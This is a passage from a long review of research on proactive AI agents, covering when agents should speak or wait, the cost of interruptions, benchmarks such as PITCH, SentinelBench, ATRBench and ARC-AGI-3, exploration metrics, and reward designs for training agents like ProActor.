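| Models, whole chat | 57.8 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| Outsiders, one turn at a time | 23.7 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| A turn chosen at random | 3.7 | 25.5 | 7.6 |

The last column covers only messages for which the group's windows overlapped. The middle column uses a lenient standard, since one willing participant is enough and a random choice succeeds a quarter of the time.

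Models that decided live were far more often early than late, posting 46.4 per cent of their messages before anyone's window had opened and 1.0 per cent after every window had closed. The early messages came about 15 turns before the nearest best turn, which may be why seeing five turns ahead helped so little.

Part of this bias comes from the task itself. A model that decides after every turn has many chances to speak too early, and once it has spoken it can't be late. If the window opens at turn 20 and the model has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each of the 19 earlier turns, it will speak too early 44 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁹). The outsiders, who hadn't been in the chats and earned a bonus for good placements, were also early 39.7 per cent of the time. They beat the average model, but the best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, found somebody's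 best turn for 32.8 per cent of the messages, compared with 23.7 per cent for the outsiders.

The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. A model judge classified 4,349 pieces of reasoning from 13 models and found that 92.8 per cent of the justifications for posting were based only on the message fitting the current topic. Only 0.14 per cent included any weighing of whether to wait for a later moment. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its question was whether to insert the message "now", with no mention that a better moment might come. The researchers suggest testing this with other prompts.

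PITCH provides much less evidence about when an agent should stay silent. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgements were that a message shouldn't appear at all, so a model that always posted something would rarely be wrong to do so. The participants also judged the timing after the chat ended, and posting a message live might have changed what people said next.

The right window also depends on the kind of action. *ProEvent* concerns agents that update a user's calendar from chat messages. If somebody asks "shall we say 9:30?", the user may already welcome information about train times, but the agent should move the meeting only once the others agree. A benchmark for such agents needs one window for offering information and another that opens later for changing the calendar.

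### When waiting is worth more than acting

The threshold rule from the previous section leaves out waiting, an option that the models in PITCH almost never considered. Waiting can be worthwhile because the user will soon take a break, as in the first section, or because the agent may learn in the meantime whether the user needs help.

Suppose, as before, that a needed warning about the moved meeting gains G = 8 points, an unneeded one loses C = 2, and p is the probability that the user needs it. Speaking now is worth pG − (1 − p)C. Now suppose that in half an hour the assistant will know whether the user has noticed the clash, perhaps because the user has changed the ticket. It can then send the warning only if the user needs it. If s is the probability that the earlier train still has seats by then, waiting is worth s × p × G. Speaking now is better only if:

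p > C / ((1 − s)G + C)

If the train is certain to sell out, s is 0 and the threshold is 20 per cent, the same as before. If there is an 80 per cent chance that seats will remain, the threshold rises to 56 per cent:

| Chance that the user needs the warning | Value of speaking now | Value of waiting (s = 0.8) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | 0.64 | Wait |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.92 | Wait |
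| 90% | 7.0 | 5.76 | Speak now |

Under the original rule, the assistant would speak in the middle row, since one point is better than none. Waiting is worth almost twice as much because the assistant avoids most of the false alarms. In the top row, the assistant should stay silent for now but keep watching. In the bottom row, the assistant is already so sure that it would learn little by waiting and might lose the seats.

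This calculation favors waiting by assuming that the assistant will learn the answer for certain, that a later warning is as useful as an earlier one, and that checking again has no downside. If any of these assumptions is false, the threshold for speaking now is lower.

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that waiting for information works. It describes a speech agent that reads a document before a meeting and speaks up if the group gets a fact wrong or can't find one. The agent keeps a list of unresolved problems, checks whether somebody has dealt with them, and intervenes only if a problem persists for more than one turn.

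The researchers tested Jarvis on 180 artificial discussions containing planted errors, gaps and corrections. When the speakers corrected an error or answered their own question, Jarvis stayed silent 97 per cent of the time. When they didn't, it intervened for 91 per cent of the missing facts and 77 per cent of the errors, and 98 per cent of its interventions came within two or three turns. In live meetings with 23 people, 85 per cent of its interventions came within two turns of the problem. So a short wait was enough to avoid most unnecessary corrections without making the necessary ones very late. But errors in a discussion are an easy case, because people often correct one another within seconds and the agent can detect those corrections. The travel assistant might wait all afternoon without getting any evidence of whether the user has noticed the clash.

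An agent may also wait because the user is busy, even when it has nothing more to learn. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested this in *When2Talk* with 41 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated self-driving car. On one set of rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On the other, it announced some events immediately, delayed others by 20 seconds and skipped the rest, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. When both versions announced an event, they used the same wording and voice.

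Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less of an interruption, but didn't trust it any more or less. The overall comparison mixes the effect of delaying messages with the effect of dropping them, so it doesn't show how much the delay contributed. The experiment is evidence that people like well-chosen delays, but it doesn't show that a model can choose them, because the researchers set the timing for each situation in advance.

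### Watching and waiting

SentinelBench, the benchmark of simulated websites described earlier, measures the trade-off between how quickly a waiting agent reacts and the resources it uses to check for changes. The tasks don't test initiative, because the user asks the agent to watch, but a proactive agent needs the same skill once it decides to wait.

The benchmark has 100 tasks on ten websites, where events such as new emails and changing share prices follow a script whatever the agent does. Some tasks only require the agent to notice something, while others require it to open messages or take an action. Maldaner and colleagues define reaction time as the number of seconds from when the user's condition becomes true to when the agent reports that it has finished.

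In 20 of the tasks the condition never becomes true, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out. Without these tasks, an agent could do well by guessing. The event is equally likely to come at any time between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, so an agent that always reported success after nine and a half minutes would pass about 36 of the 38 tasks that only require noticing, although its reports would come nearly five minutes late on average. It would fail all 20 tasks in which the condition never becomes true.

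The table adds reaction times to the earlier results for GPT-5.4 with a sleep timer and with a page monitor. Once a second, the monitor compares the page's text with an earlier copy, and it calls the model only when something new appears.

| Tool and longest task | Tasks completed (%) | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, 10 minutes | 68 | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
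| Page monitor, 10 minutes | 75 | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| Sleep, 40 minutes | 56 | $4.65 | 39 seconds |
| Page monitor, 40 minutes | 69 | $0.48 | 55 seconds |

With the sleep tool, the agents usually slept for only five to ten seconds at a time or didn't sleep at all. This made GPT-5.4 slightly faster and much more expensive. On the longer tasks, it cost $4.17 more and reacted 16 seconds sooner, or about 26 cents per second gained. That could be worth paying for concert tickets that sell out in a minute, but it's hardly worth it for a meeting the next morning.

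The interval between checks probably explains only a small part of the reaction time. An agent that checks every ten seconds should see a change after about five seconds on average, but the median reaction took around 40 seconds. The rest must include the time the model needs to read the page, decide, carry out any action and report back.

Reaction time can make a weak agent look better than it is, because Maldaner and colleagues calculate it only for tasks that the agent completed. GPT-4o with the page monitor had a median reaction time of 23 seconds, less than half of GPT-5.4's, but it completed only 48 per cent of all tasks and 12 per cent of those that required an action. Its fast reactions came mostly from the easier tasks. The models also ran on different servers, which makes their speeds hard to compare.

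In SentinelBench, the window for acting opens but hardly ever closes. For example, once the share price has reached $500, an agent can report it at any time before the end and still succeed. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues acknowledge in Microsoft's paper, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, that it doesn't yet include tasks where the agent must act at once, such as buying a share during a brief dip in its price. A slow agent would fail such tasks, as the travel assistant does if the seats sell out. A test with closing windows would show whether the cheaper tool's extra 16 seconds matter.

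### The price of an interruption

The money in SentinelBench is spent on computing. An interruption also takes the user's time and attention, which researchers were measuring long before language-model agents existed.

That research found that how much a message disrupts someone depends on when it arrives. As Hamid and colleagues summarise it, people interrupted in the middle of an activity took longer, made more errors and felt more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted between activities. Messages felt less burdensome when they were held back until the person changed activity. Other researchers built models that predicted when a person could be interrupted and delayed notifications until then.

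In the 2026 survey *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An argues that researchers from 1999 to 2017 rigorously studied the downsides of interrupting users but had no software capable of giving much help. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can help, but their developers have rediscovered those downsides only piecemeal. Some penalise false alarms, while others consider mental effort, social awkwardness or computing power. According to An, nobody has combined these, and the earlier and later researchers hardly cite each other.

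The survey therefore proposes a benchmark for timing in everyday situations, with an explicit penalty for interrupting. Suppose two assistants each send ten messages in a week, eight of them useful, and neither misses a need. Both have 80 per cent precision and perfect recall, so their F1 is the same. Now suppose each useful message gains 8 points, and every message loses 1 point if sent during a break or 5 points if sent during a presentation. The assistant that always waits for breaks scores 64 − 10 = 54 points, while the one that always interrupts presentations scores 64 − 50 = 14. Like F1, a measure that only checks whether a message arrives while help would be useful can't separate the two assistants if the break and the presentation both fall within that window.

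To try out the design, Tao An had a program score several reference policies using 131.5 hours of seeded labels (labels planted for the test). The measures distinguished the policies, which is a necessary first step but doesn't establish that the penalties match the burden an interruption places on a real person.

Those values will be hard to set, because they differ between people and probably change with every message an agent sends. PITCH evaluates one message at a time, so it can't show whether a group that welcomes an agent's first message would still welcome its fifth. To find out, researchers would have to let an agent interrupt the same people repeatedly and record how their tolerance changes.

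## Measuring initiative whose payoff comes late

All these timing measures require someone to see within minutes or hours whether an action helped, but some useful actions take much longer to help. Suppose that on Monday, while booking the original train, the travel assistant could ask how early the user is willing to leave home. The answer doesn't affect that booking. But if the meeting moves on Wednesday while nobody can reach the user, the assistant needs the answer to decide about the earlier train.

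If the assistant skips the question, nothing in Monday's record looks wrong. To work out how much the question would have helped, a tester has to know what the user would have answered and which tasks will come up later, and normally knows neither. If the meeting never moves, the question looks like a waste of the user's time. Benefits that come late and rarely make a model as hard to score as it is to train, a difficulty explained earlier.

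A tester can handle a late payoff by deciding later events in advance, so that the payoff is sure to come, or by scoring what the agent finds out along the way, without waiting for the payoff.

### ATRBench

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou et al., 2026) took the first approach with ATRBench ("ATR" stands for "ask to remember"). In its opening example, a user dislikes crowded or loud events but doesn't volunteer this. An agent that asks about it while helping with an earlier event can later decline an invitation to a crowded one, while an agent that never asks accepts the invitation.

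The benchmark's 20 simulated users have 284 hidden preferences in total, which Wu and colleagues call standing rules. Each rule goes against what a helpful agent would otherwise do. For example, one user wants the agent to reply "tentative" to an invitation that clashes with another event, whereas most agents would accept or decline.

In the learning phase, the agent helps each user with 22 to 38 everyday tasks, one per session. The user, played by GPT-5.4, doesn't volunteer the hidden rules, but the agent may ask about general preferences as it works. Two further model calls check whether the agent has asked such a question and whether it matches a hidden rule. If it does, the user gives the answer written for that rule, and otherwise the user claims to have no strong preference. In one session, Gemini 3 Flash drafted a message, sent it once the user approved, and then asked whether it should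 always draft messages of that kind first. This matched the rule that the user wants to review editorial or culturally sensitive messages before they go out.

In the test phase, the agent has the transcripts of all these sessions but can no longer contact the user. It gets one task for each rule:

Test-session accuracy = test sessions in which the agent's first relevant action follows the rule / all test sessions

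Wu and colleagues calculate this for each user and then average over the 20 users. A later correction doesn't count, because an absent user couldn't ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, failed a test by accepting an invitation that called for a tentative reply, even though it later tried to reschedule.

A low score could mean that the agent never asked, asked about the wrong things or forgot the answers, so Wu and colleagues also report:

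- the number of questions about standing rules per learning session
- precision, the share of those questions that match a hidden rule
- coverage, the share of hidden rules that the agent uncovers
- application, the share of uncovered rules that the agent follows in the tests (counting only rules about a kind of action that came up in the learning phase).

### How little the agents asked

Eight models took the test under four conditions. They had no instruction about asking, a prompt that encouraged it, an order to ask one question in every session, or the relevant preference itself. These are the accuracies of five of them:

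| Model | No instruction (%) | Encouraged to ask (%) | Ordered to ask (%) | Given the preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |

Telling agents the preference raises their scores by between 62.1 points (MiniMax M2.7) and 76.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Much of this gap comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the tests. They kept a test only if models that knew the preference usually passed and models without it usually failed. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how often unspoken preferences cause agents to fail in ordinary use.

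The agents closed little of the gap, even with the encouraging prompt, which explains what a standing rule is and tells the agent to weigh the user's patience against future mistakes. Six of the eight models still asked at most one question in every seven sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, gaining 11.9 points, or 15.5 per cent of its gap.

Ordering the agents to ask didn't help much more. Seven models obeyed, and MiniMax M2.7 mostly ignored the order. But only 6 to 10 per cent of the seven models' questions matched a hidden rule, and the largest recovery was 14.1 per cent. The table shows how three models' behaviour changed from encouragement to an order:

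| Model | Questions per session | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Application (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.14 → 1.01 | 22 → 9 | 7 → 16 | 98 → 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.51 → 1.01 | 13 → 9 | 12 → 14 | 78 → 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 → 1.00 | 10 → 6 | 13 → 11 | 89 → 87 |

Agents usually acted on the preferences they uncovered, so their main problem was knowing what to ask. They applied those preferences less often under the order, but each condition ran only once and the agents uncovered different rules in each, so the order itself may not be the cause.

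The tests seem sound. One of the researchers checked 100 of the rules by hand and found 3 tests that an agent could pass without knowing the rule and 8 with more than one reasonable answer. Both faults would make the gap look smaller than it is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with two of the models, the gap never fell below 62.7 points.

A bigger weakness is that the paper gives no human score, so we don't know how much of the gap good questions could close. For 28 per cent of the rules, none of the learning sessions involved the relevant kind of action, so even a perceptive assistant would have had to guess that the subject was worth raising.

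### What a question has to earn

Wu and colleagues define the value of an agent's way of asking as its usefulness in later tasks minus the cost of the questions:

V = E[U] − C

Test-session accuracy measures how useful an agent's questions are but not the burden of answering them, and including that burden can change the result. Claude Opus 4.7's figures imply that it asked each user about 4 questions and uncovered 1 rule when encouraged to ask, compared with about 29 questions and 2.2 rules when ordered to. The roughly 25 extra questions raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, or about half an additional correct test per user.

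Suppose that the agent always follows the preferences it uncovers, and that the user loses 1 point for each question and gains 8 points each time one of those preferences matters. If each preference matters once, as in ATRBench, the user gains 8 − 4 = 4 points when the agent asks sparingly and loses about 11 when it asks constantly. If each preference matters five times, the user gains 36 points when the agent asks sparingly and 59 when it asks constantly.

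How much an agent should ask therefore depends on whether it will help the user for a week or for years. ATRBench can't show whether an agent asks too much or too little for that length of time, because it tests each rule once. It also uses fixed preferences, while real ones can change or depend on the occasion, which would make an old answer less useful.

### Exploration and the final reward

A shopping agent faces similar uncertainty within a single task. Suppose it has found a shoe that fits the request, and the next page might have a cheaper one. The agent receives a reward only when it buys something.

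Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, found that small models trained to use WebShop, a simulated online shop, almost never looked further by moving to the next page, going back or returning to the home page. These made up at most 1.04 per cent of their actions under each of four training methods. The human demonstrations used for training contained hardly any of these actions either. A record of someone buying the right item doesn't show the searching they would have needed to do if they hadn't known where it was.

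To measure exploration, Guan and colleagues count the products an agent sees in lists and the products it opens. They compare both counts with the average for agents that have only learned to imitate demonstrations. X_seen and X_opened are the proportions by which the counts exceed that average, or zero if they don't. The amount of extra exploration, P, and its efficiency, Eff, are then:

P = 1 − e^−(X_seen + X_opened)

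Eff = R × P − (1 − R) × P = P(2R − 1)

R is the final reward, between 0 and 1. The first part of Eff is called effective exploration and the second is called wasted exploration. The exponential keeps P below 1, so more browsing can't raise an agent's score without limit.

If the average agent sees ten products and opens one, an agent that sees fifteen and opens two has an X_seen of 0.5, an X_opened of 1 and a P of about 0.78. Its efficiency is 0.78 if it buys exactly the right product, zero if its reward is 0.5, and −0.47 if its reward is 0.2.

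The formula doesn't measure whether the browsing helped. An agent that finds the right product immediately and buys it scores zero, but one that browses three more pages before buying the same product gets a high score. Guan and colleagues themselves warn that the measure can overstate effective exploration in successful runs when the exploration had nothing to do with the success.

It can also undervalue exploration that helps. Guan and colleagues trained agents with a method called SAFARI. GPT-4o first explored the shop while keeping a branching record of what it had tried, and a smaller model learned to imitate its best successful attempts. The smaller model then learned to prefer actions that led to higher rewards when the researchers simulated the rest of the task. They compared the result with IPR, an earlier training method, and grouped the tasks by how well IPR did:

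| Tasks | Reward, IPR → SAFARI | Steps, IPR → SAFARI | Efficiency, IPR → SAFARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (80) | 1.00 → 0.89 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| Medium (74) | 0.65 → 0.70 | 4.1 → 5.4 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| Hard (44) | 0.23 → 0.45 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 0.00 → −0.12 |
| All (198) | 0.70 → 0.72 | 4.1 → 5.4 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The reward nearly doubled on the hard tasks while the efficiency score fell, but on the easy tasks the reward fell and the efficiency score rose. A developer who chose between these agents by efficiency would therefore pick the one with the lower reward on both sets of tasks.

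SAFARI's agent explored more on harder tasks, which is a sensible pattern. But the grouping exaggerates the contrast in rewards. Tasks counted as easy if IPR got full marks on them, so SAFARI could only equal it or do worse there, and the hard group includes tasks on which IPR fell short only by chance. The overall improvement on the shopping tasks was small. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, SAFARI also beat the best rival method at database queries (0.73 against 0.67) and simulated science experiments (0.61 against 0.57).

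A simpler ratio avoids rewarding aimless browsing. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) divides the smallest number of turns that could solve a problem by the number the agent used, and gives zero for failure. An agent that takes 20 turns to solve a five-turn problem scores 0.25. However, the tester must know the minimum, which is possible for a designed puzzle but rarely for a task like managing a user's inbox.

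### Telling exploration from exploitation

Exploration means looking for new information, and exploitation means acting on information the agent already has. An agent that never opens the ticket has failed to explore, while one that opens it, sees the clash and carries on sorting email has failed to exploit what it found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish these failures by looking at an agent's actions, without reading its reasoning.

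Their agents move one square at a time around a partly hidden grid, looking for tasks that they must complete in a certain order. The tasks have meaningless codes for names, so general knowledge is no help. An agent may pass a task before it is ready and have to return later. At each step, its situation determines where it should be heading:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
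|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited squares | Exploration error |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Another task is ready and no unvisited squares are in reach | That task | Exploitation error |
| Another task is ready and unvisited squares remain | Either | Both |

A move is wasted if it doesn't take the agent closer to any useful destination. This test isn't enough when there are several destinations, because an agent could pace back and forth between them and always be getting closer to one. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which starts again whenever the agent makes progress:

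S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops the agent has closed, e is the number of times it has crossed between the same two squares after the first two crossings, and n is the number of times it has visited the same square after the first two visits. With several destinations, any move that raises S without making progress is also an error. An agent can therefore step to a neighbouring square and back without penalty, but a third crossing between those squares counts as an error.

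Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1 per cent. This partly reflects the design of the game, since an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. In an office where the problems are easy to see, exploitation errors could matter much more, as they did in *Read and Ignore*.

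Some of what looked like poor exploration was poor record-keeping. When the harness gave the models a running summary of the squares and tasks they had found, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63 to 93 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 52 to 89 per cent. In a separate comparison, a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63 to 80 per cent, while one to prioritise exploitation lowered it from 63 to 50 per cent.

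Agents with similar final results can differ in how they explore. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every game, but Gemini kept visiting new squares in the second half while Claude tended to head straight for known targets. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) also shows this, using a measure of how much an ideal decision-maker could have earned from what the agent discovered. Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini earned similar returns but differed significantly in how well they explored.

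Models can also get the balance wrong in either direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a fixed budget for simulated laboratory tests with noisy results. Three spent most of it retesting promising candidates, and one relied too readily on single readings in some of the tests. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and with real protein data it helped two of them choose much better. So the models had retested partly because they had not come up with enough new candidates. Older and smaller models may have a simpler problem. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B often spent the rest of its budget near the first good result it found.

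### Exploration checkpoint coverage

Another approach is to list everything worth discovering and count how much of it the agent finds. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, call this exploration checkpoint coverage:

Coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

The checkpoints come from the internal data of text-based games set in households, a science laboratory and a crafting world. A checkpoint can be a place, an object or an action, such as opening a drawer, and reaching the same one again earns no further credit. A program finds checkpoints by matching the game's text, so no model has to judge whether the agent explored well.

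Ye and colleagues gave each agent up to 100 steps and no task except to explore. They then gave that agent's notes to a second agent, which always ran on Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the notes changed the second agent's success at ordinary tasks. This measures a late payoff directly, because the exploring agent doesn't know what the tasks will be.

| Explorer | Coverage (%) | Change in the other agent's success (points) |
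|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, after GRPO on tasks only | 18.8 | −0.8 |

Notes from poor explorers did slight harm, perhaps because they were incomplete or distracting. But notes from the explorer with the lowest coverage did less harm than those from the two explorers with the next-lowest coverage, so coverage isn't a perfect guide to usefulness.

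Training Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks cut its coverage by a third. One agent trained this way looked at a bedroom, wrote "done" at the first step and found none of the checkpoints. In the same bedroom, an agent that was also rewarded for coverage took 49 steps, found 87 per cent of the checkpoints and learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

The extra reward also helped with requested tasks. When Ye and colleagues used coverage as the reward in one of every six training attempts, Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent. Letting it explore before each task raised the rate to 79.5 per cent, but exploring first did not help the agent trained only on tasks.

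For the moved meeting, a tester could make the ticket a checkpoint and give the assistant credit for opening it before anyone knows whether the meeting will move. But full coverage would be a bad goal, because an assistant that opened every email and folder would score 100 per cent while running up a large bill and reading a great deal it had no reason to read. Ye and colleagues also told their agents to be curious and explore, so coverage measures how well an agent explores on request, and an agent with a high score might never start exploring unprompted.

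### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. The agent has to work out the goal by trying things and seeing what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with a "provider adapter", a setup specific to the model's developer. Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent to win the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs can run offline.

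Scores depend heavily on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter but 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The lower score came with reasoning at its maximum setting, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, so low reasoning effort doesn't explain it.

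Memory probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high and worked more efficiently when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense older parts of the session instead of losing them. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

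A low action count suggests that the agent chose informative experiments and learned from them. A high count may mean that it explored badly, or that it forgot earlier experiments and had to repeat them. An agent can also take fewer actions by reasoning longer before each one, and the count leaves out that reasoning. To compare how well two models explore, researchers would have to give them the same memory and report how much they reasoned as well as how many actions they took.

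Action counts measure how efficiently an agent finds a goal that nobody has stated, which is one part of initiative. In that respect, the games resemble the moved meeting more than online shopping does, because the shopper's request states what to buy. But the harness starts each game and keeps prompting the agent for moves, so the counts don't measure whether the agent would have started on its own. Every game also has a goal, so the agent never has to decide that nothing needs doing.

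## Training agents to start useful actions at the right time

Training experiments can test explanations for why agents are passive or act at the wrong time. If an agent waits because it was never rewarded for acting, a different reward should make it act. If it plans badly, practice at following up what it finds should help. If the harness is at fault, better software should improve the agent even when the model's weights never change. Researchers have tried all of these, and with most of the methods, agents improved more at choosing what to do than at choosing when to do it.

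### Imitating examples of good help

The simplest method is to train a model to reproduce many examples of good help. Lu and colleagues did this for ProactiveBench, using GPT-4o to invent users, their activities and the events that followed. Training on the 6,790 events took about two hours on eight GPUs. Precision rose from 38 to 50 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44 to 50 per cent for Qwen2 7B.

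Training improved both models' suggestions but barely reduced how often they made them. Judging by their published scores, Llama made suggestions at about 98 per cent of events before training and 93 per cent after, while Qwen2 went from about 99 to 98 per cent. Lu and colleagues observed that the trained models still tended to help as much as possible. This may be partly because most events in the training data come with a suggestion.

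Liu and colleagues tested more directly what such examples teach about timing. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write suggestions in the same way, and counted it as choosing to act whenever it wrote one. They trained another copy to answer yes or no when asked whether to act. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen event that needs help above one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The copy that wrote suggestions reached 0.505, and the yes-or-no copy reached 0.668. The yes-or-no copy was also trained on equal numbers of events with and without help, which may have contributed as much to its higher AUC as the question it had to answer.

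Ding and colleagues object to imitation because it penalises good answers that differ from the annotated one, which is also their objection to tests with a single correct moment. They tried imitation on Qwen2.5-14B by training either a small set of added weights (an adapter) or the whole model. The table compares these two models with two versions of ProActor, their agent trained by reinforcement learning, on customer-service conversations. "Match" measures how well the details of a proposed action, such as an order number, agree with the reference.

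| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Match | Proactive timing | Share marked ready | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 0.295 | 0.224 | 0.515 | 0.077 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.423 | 0.184 | 0.279 | 0.031 |
| Imitation, adapter | 0.272 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.091 |
| Imitation, whole model | 0.482 | 0.114 | 0.130 | 0.003 |
| ProActor, judge's reward | 0.426 | 0.235 | 0.546 | 0.071 |
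| ProActor, shifting reward | 0.431 | 0.252 | 0.521 | 0.109 |

The two models trained by imitation failed in opposite ways. The adapter version acted readily but often got the details wrong. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it had learned when to act but not what to do. But the untrained model behaved much the same way when it didn't reason, so the adapter may have learned very little. The fully trained version matched the references best but hardly ever committed to an action. Accurate imitation would produce this result if most reference actions are still pending at any given turn.

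### Rewarding each turn

ProActor uses GRPO, but applies it to one turn of a conversation at a time:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes several alternative sets of proposed actions.
2. A reward scores each set.
3. GRPO compares the scores and makes the better sets more likely.

Scoring each turn makes credit assignment much easier. The customer-service conversations average about 21 turns, so if a well-timed order lookup adds 0.5 to the reward at one turn, it adds only about 0.02 to the average over the whole conversation. Small differences at other turns could easily hide that gain, and GRPO would credit all 21 turns equally. With a reward for each turn, the full 0.5 goes to the proposals that included the lookup.

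The reward also has to define a good proposal. Ding and colleagues found that rewarding only the match with the reference made agents cautious, while rewarding only the verdict of a model judge, which scored proposals against a written description of proactive behaviour, made them bold and less accurate. They therefore combined the two:

R = (1 − λ) × match + λ × judge's score

Here λ is the weight on the judge's score. In the "shifting reward" version, λ rises from 0 to 0.3 during training, so the model first learns which actions fit and then gets increasing credit for timing.

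The choice of reward strongly affected initiative in agents trained on the home-loan conversations between mortgage advisers and clients. All the agents below started from the same model and trained on the same 774 conversations.

| Reward | Match | Proactive timing | Share marked ready | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match only | 0.389 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Average match only | 0.470 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
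| Judge only | 0.206 | 0.085 | 0.465 | 0.036 |
| Best match, λ rising to 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.013 |
| Average match, λ rising to 0.3 | 0.417 | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Average match, λ constant at 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.061 | 0.224 | 0.015 |

Changing only what the agents were rewarded for raised the share of actions marked ready from about 2 per cent to 47 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that training can make an agent passive or eager. It doesn't support sparse reward as the cause, though, because every agent received a reward at every turn.

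The mixture itself seems to matter more than the gradual shift. In six pairs of home-loan runs, the run that apparently kept λ constant ranked higher overall than the one whose λ rose to the same value. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the constant-λ runs gave the judge's score more weight over the whole of training, but it gives no reason to prefer a gradual shift.

### What ProActor gained

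On customer-service conversations, the shifting reward raised the agent's proactive timing score to 0.25, the highest of any agent tested. About a quarter of its proposals came no later than the reference period. The reward also raised the fault rate to 0.11, higher than that of any agent trained by imitation or only prompted. About one in nine of the actions the agent marked ready didn't belong in the conversation.

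The size of ProActor's gain depends on which untrained model it is compared with. Against the untrained model with reasoning, multiplying the averages suggests that ProActor marked roughly 190 more suitable actions ready per 1,000 proposals, along with 48 more faults. That is a net benefit unless a fault does more than about four times as much harm as a suitable action does good. The untrained model without reasoning was already almost as quick to act as ProActor. Its timing score was only 0.03 lower, and ProActor's own score varied by about that much across its last four saved versions. Compared with that model, ProActor mainly improved the details of its actions.

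Some of the improvement could also come from acting before the customer has supplied the necessary facts, since the timing score doesn't penalise that.

Ding and colleagues rank the agents by the harmonic mean of their timing and match scores. On customer service, the judge-only version scored highest, at 0.73, followed by the shifting version at 0.68 and the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.63. On home loans, prompted models took the top three places. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning scored 0.73, two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.73 and 0.70, and ProActor's shifting version scored 0.62.

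The reversal has several possible causes. The home-loan conversations are more than twice as long as the customer-service ones, and there are only about a seventh as many to train on. Qwen2.5-14B also started with a much lower timing score there, 0.012. The shifting reward raised it to 0.050, still below Gemini's 0.076. The smaller model may also be worse at following long conversations, which the better reward didn't make up for.

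The choice of judge seems to have little effect on the results. In a smaller experiment with 100 training conversations, agents trained with judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had timing scores between 0.17 and 0.19. But all of ProActor's training used one compressed 14-billion-parameter model, and the researchers measured proposals without carrying them out. The harness also called the model at every turn, so the experiment can't show whether training would help an agent that has to start without being called.

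### Adding a controller

Liu and colleagues trained the small controller described earlier, which decides when to call the language model, without changing the model itself. The controller has 1.16 million trainable parameters, plus a fixed text encoder with 109 million.

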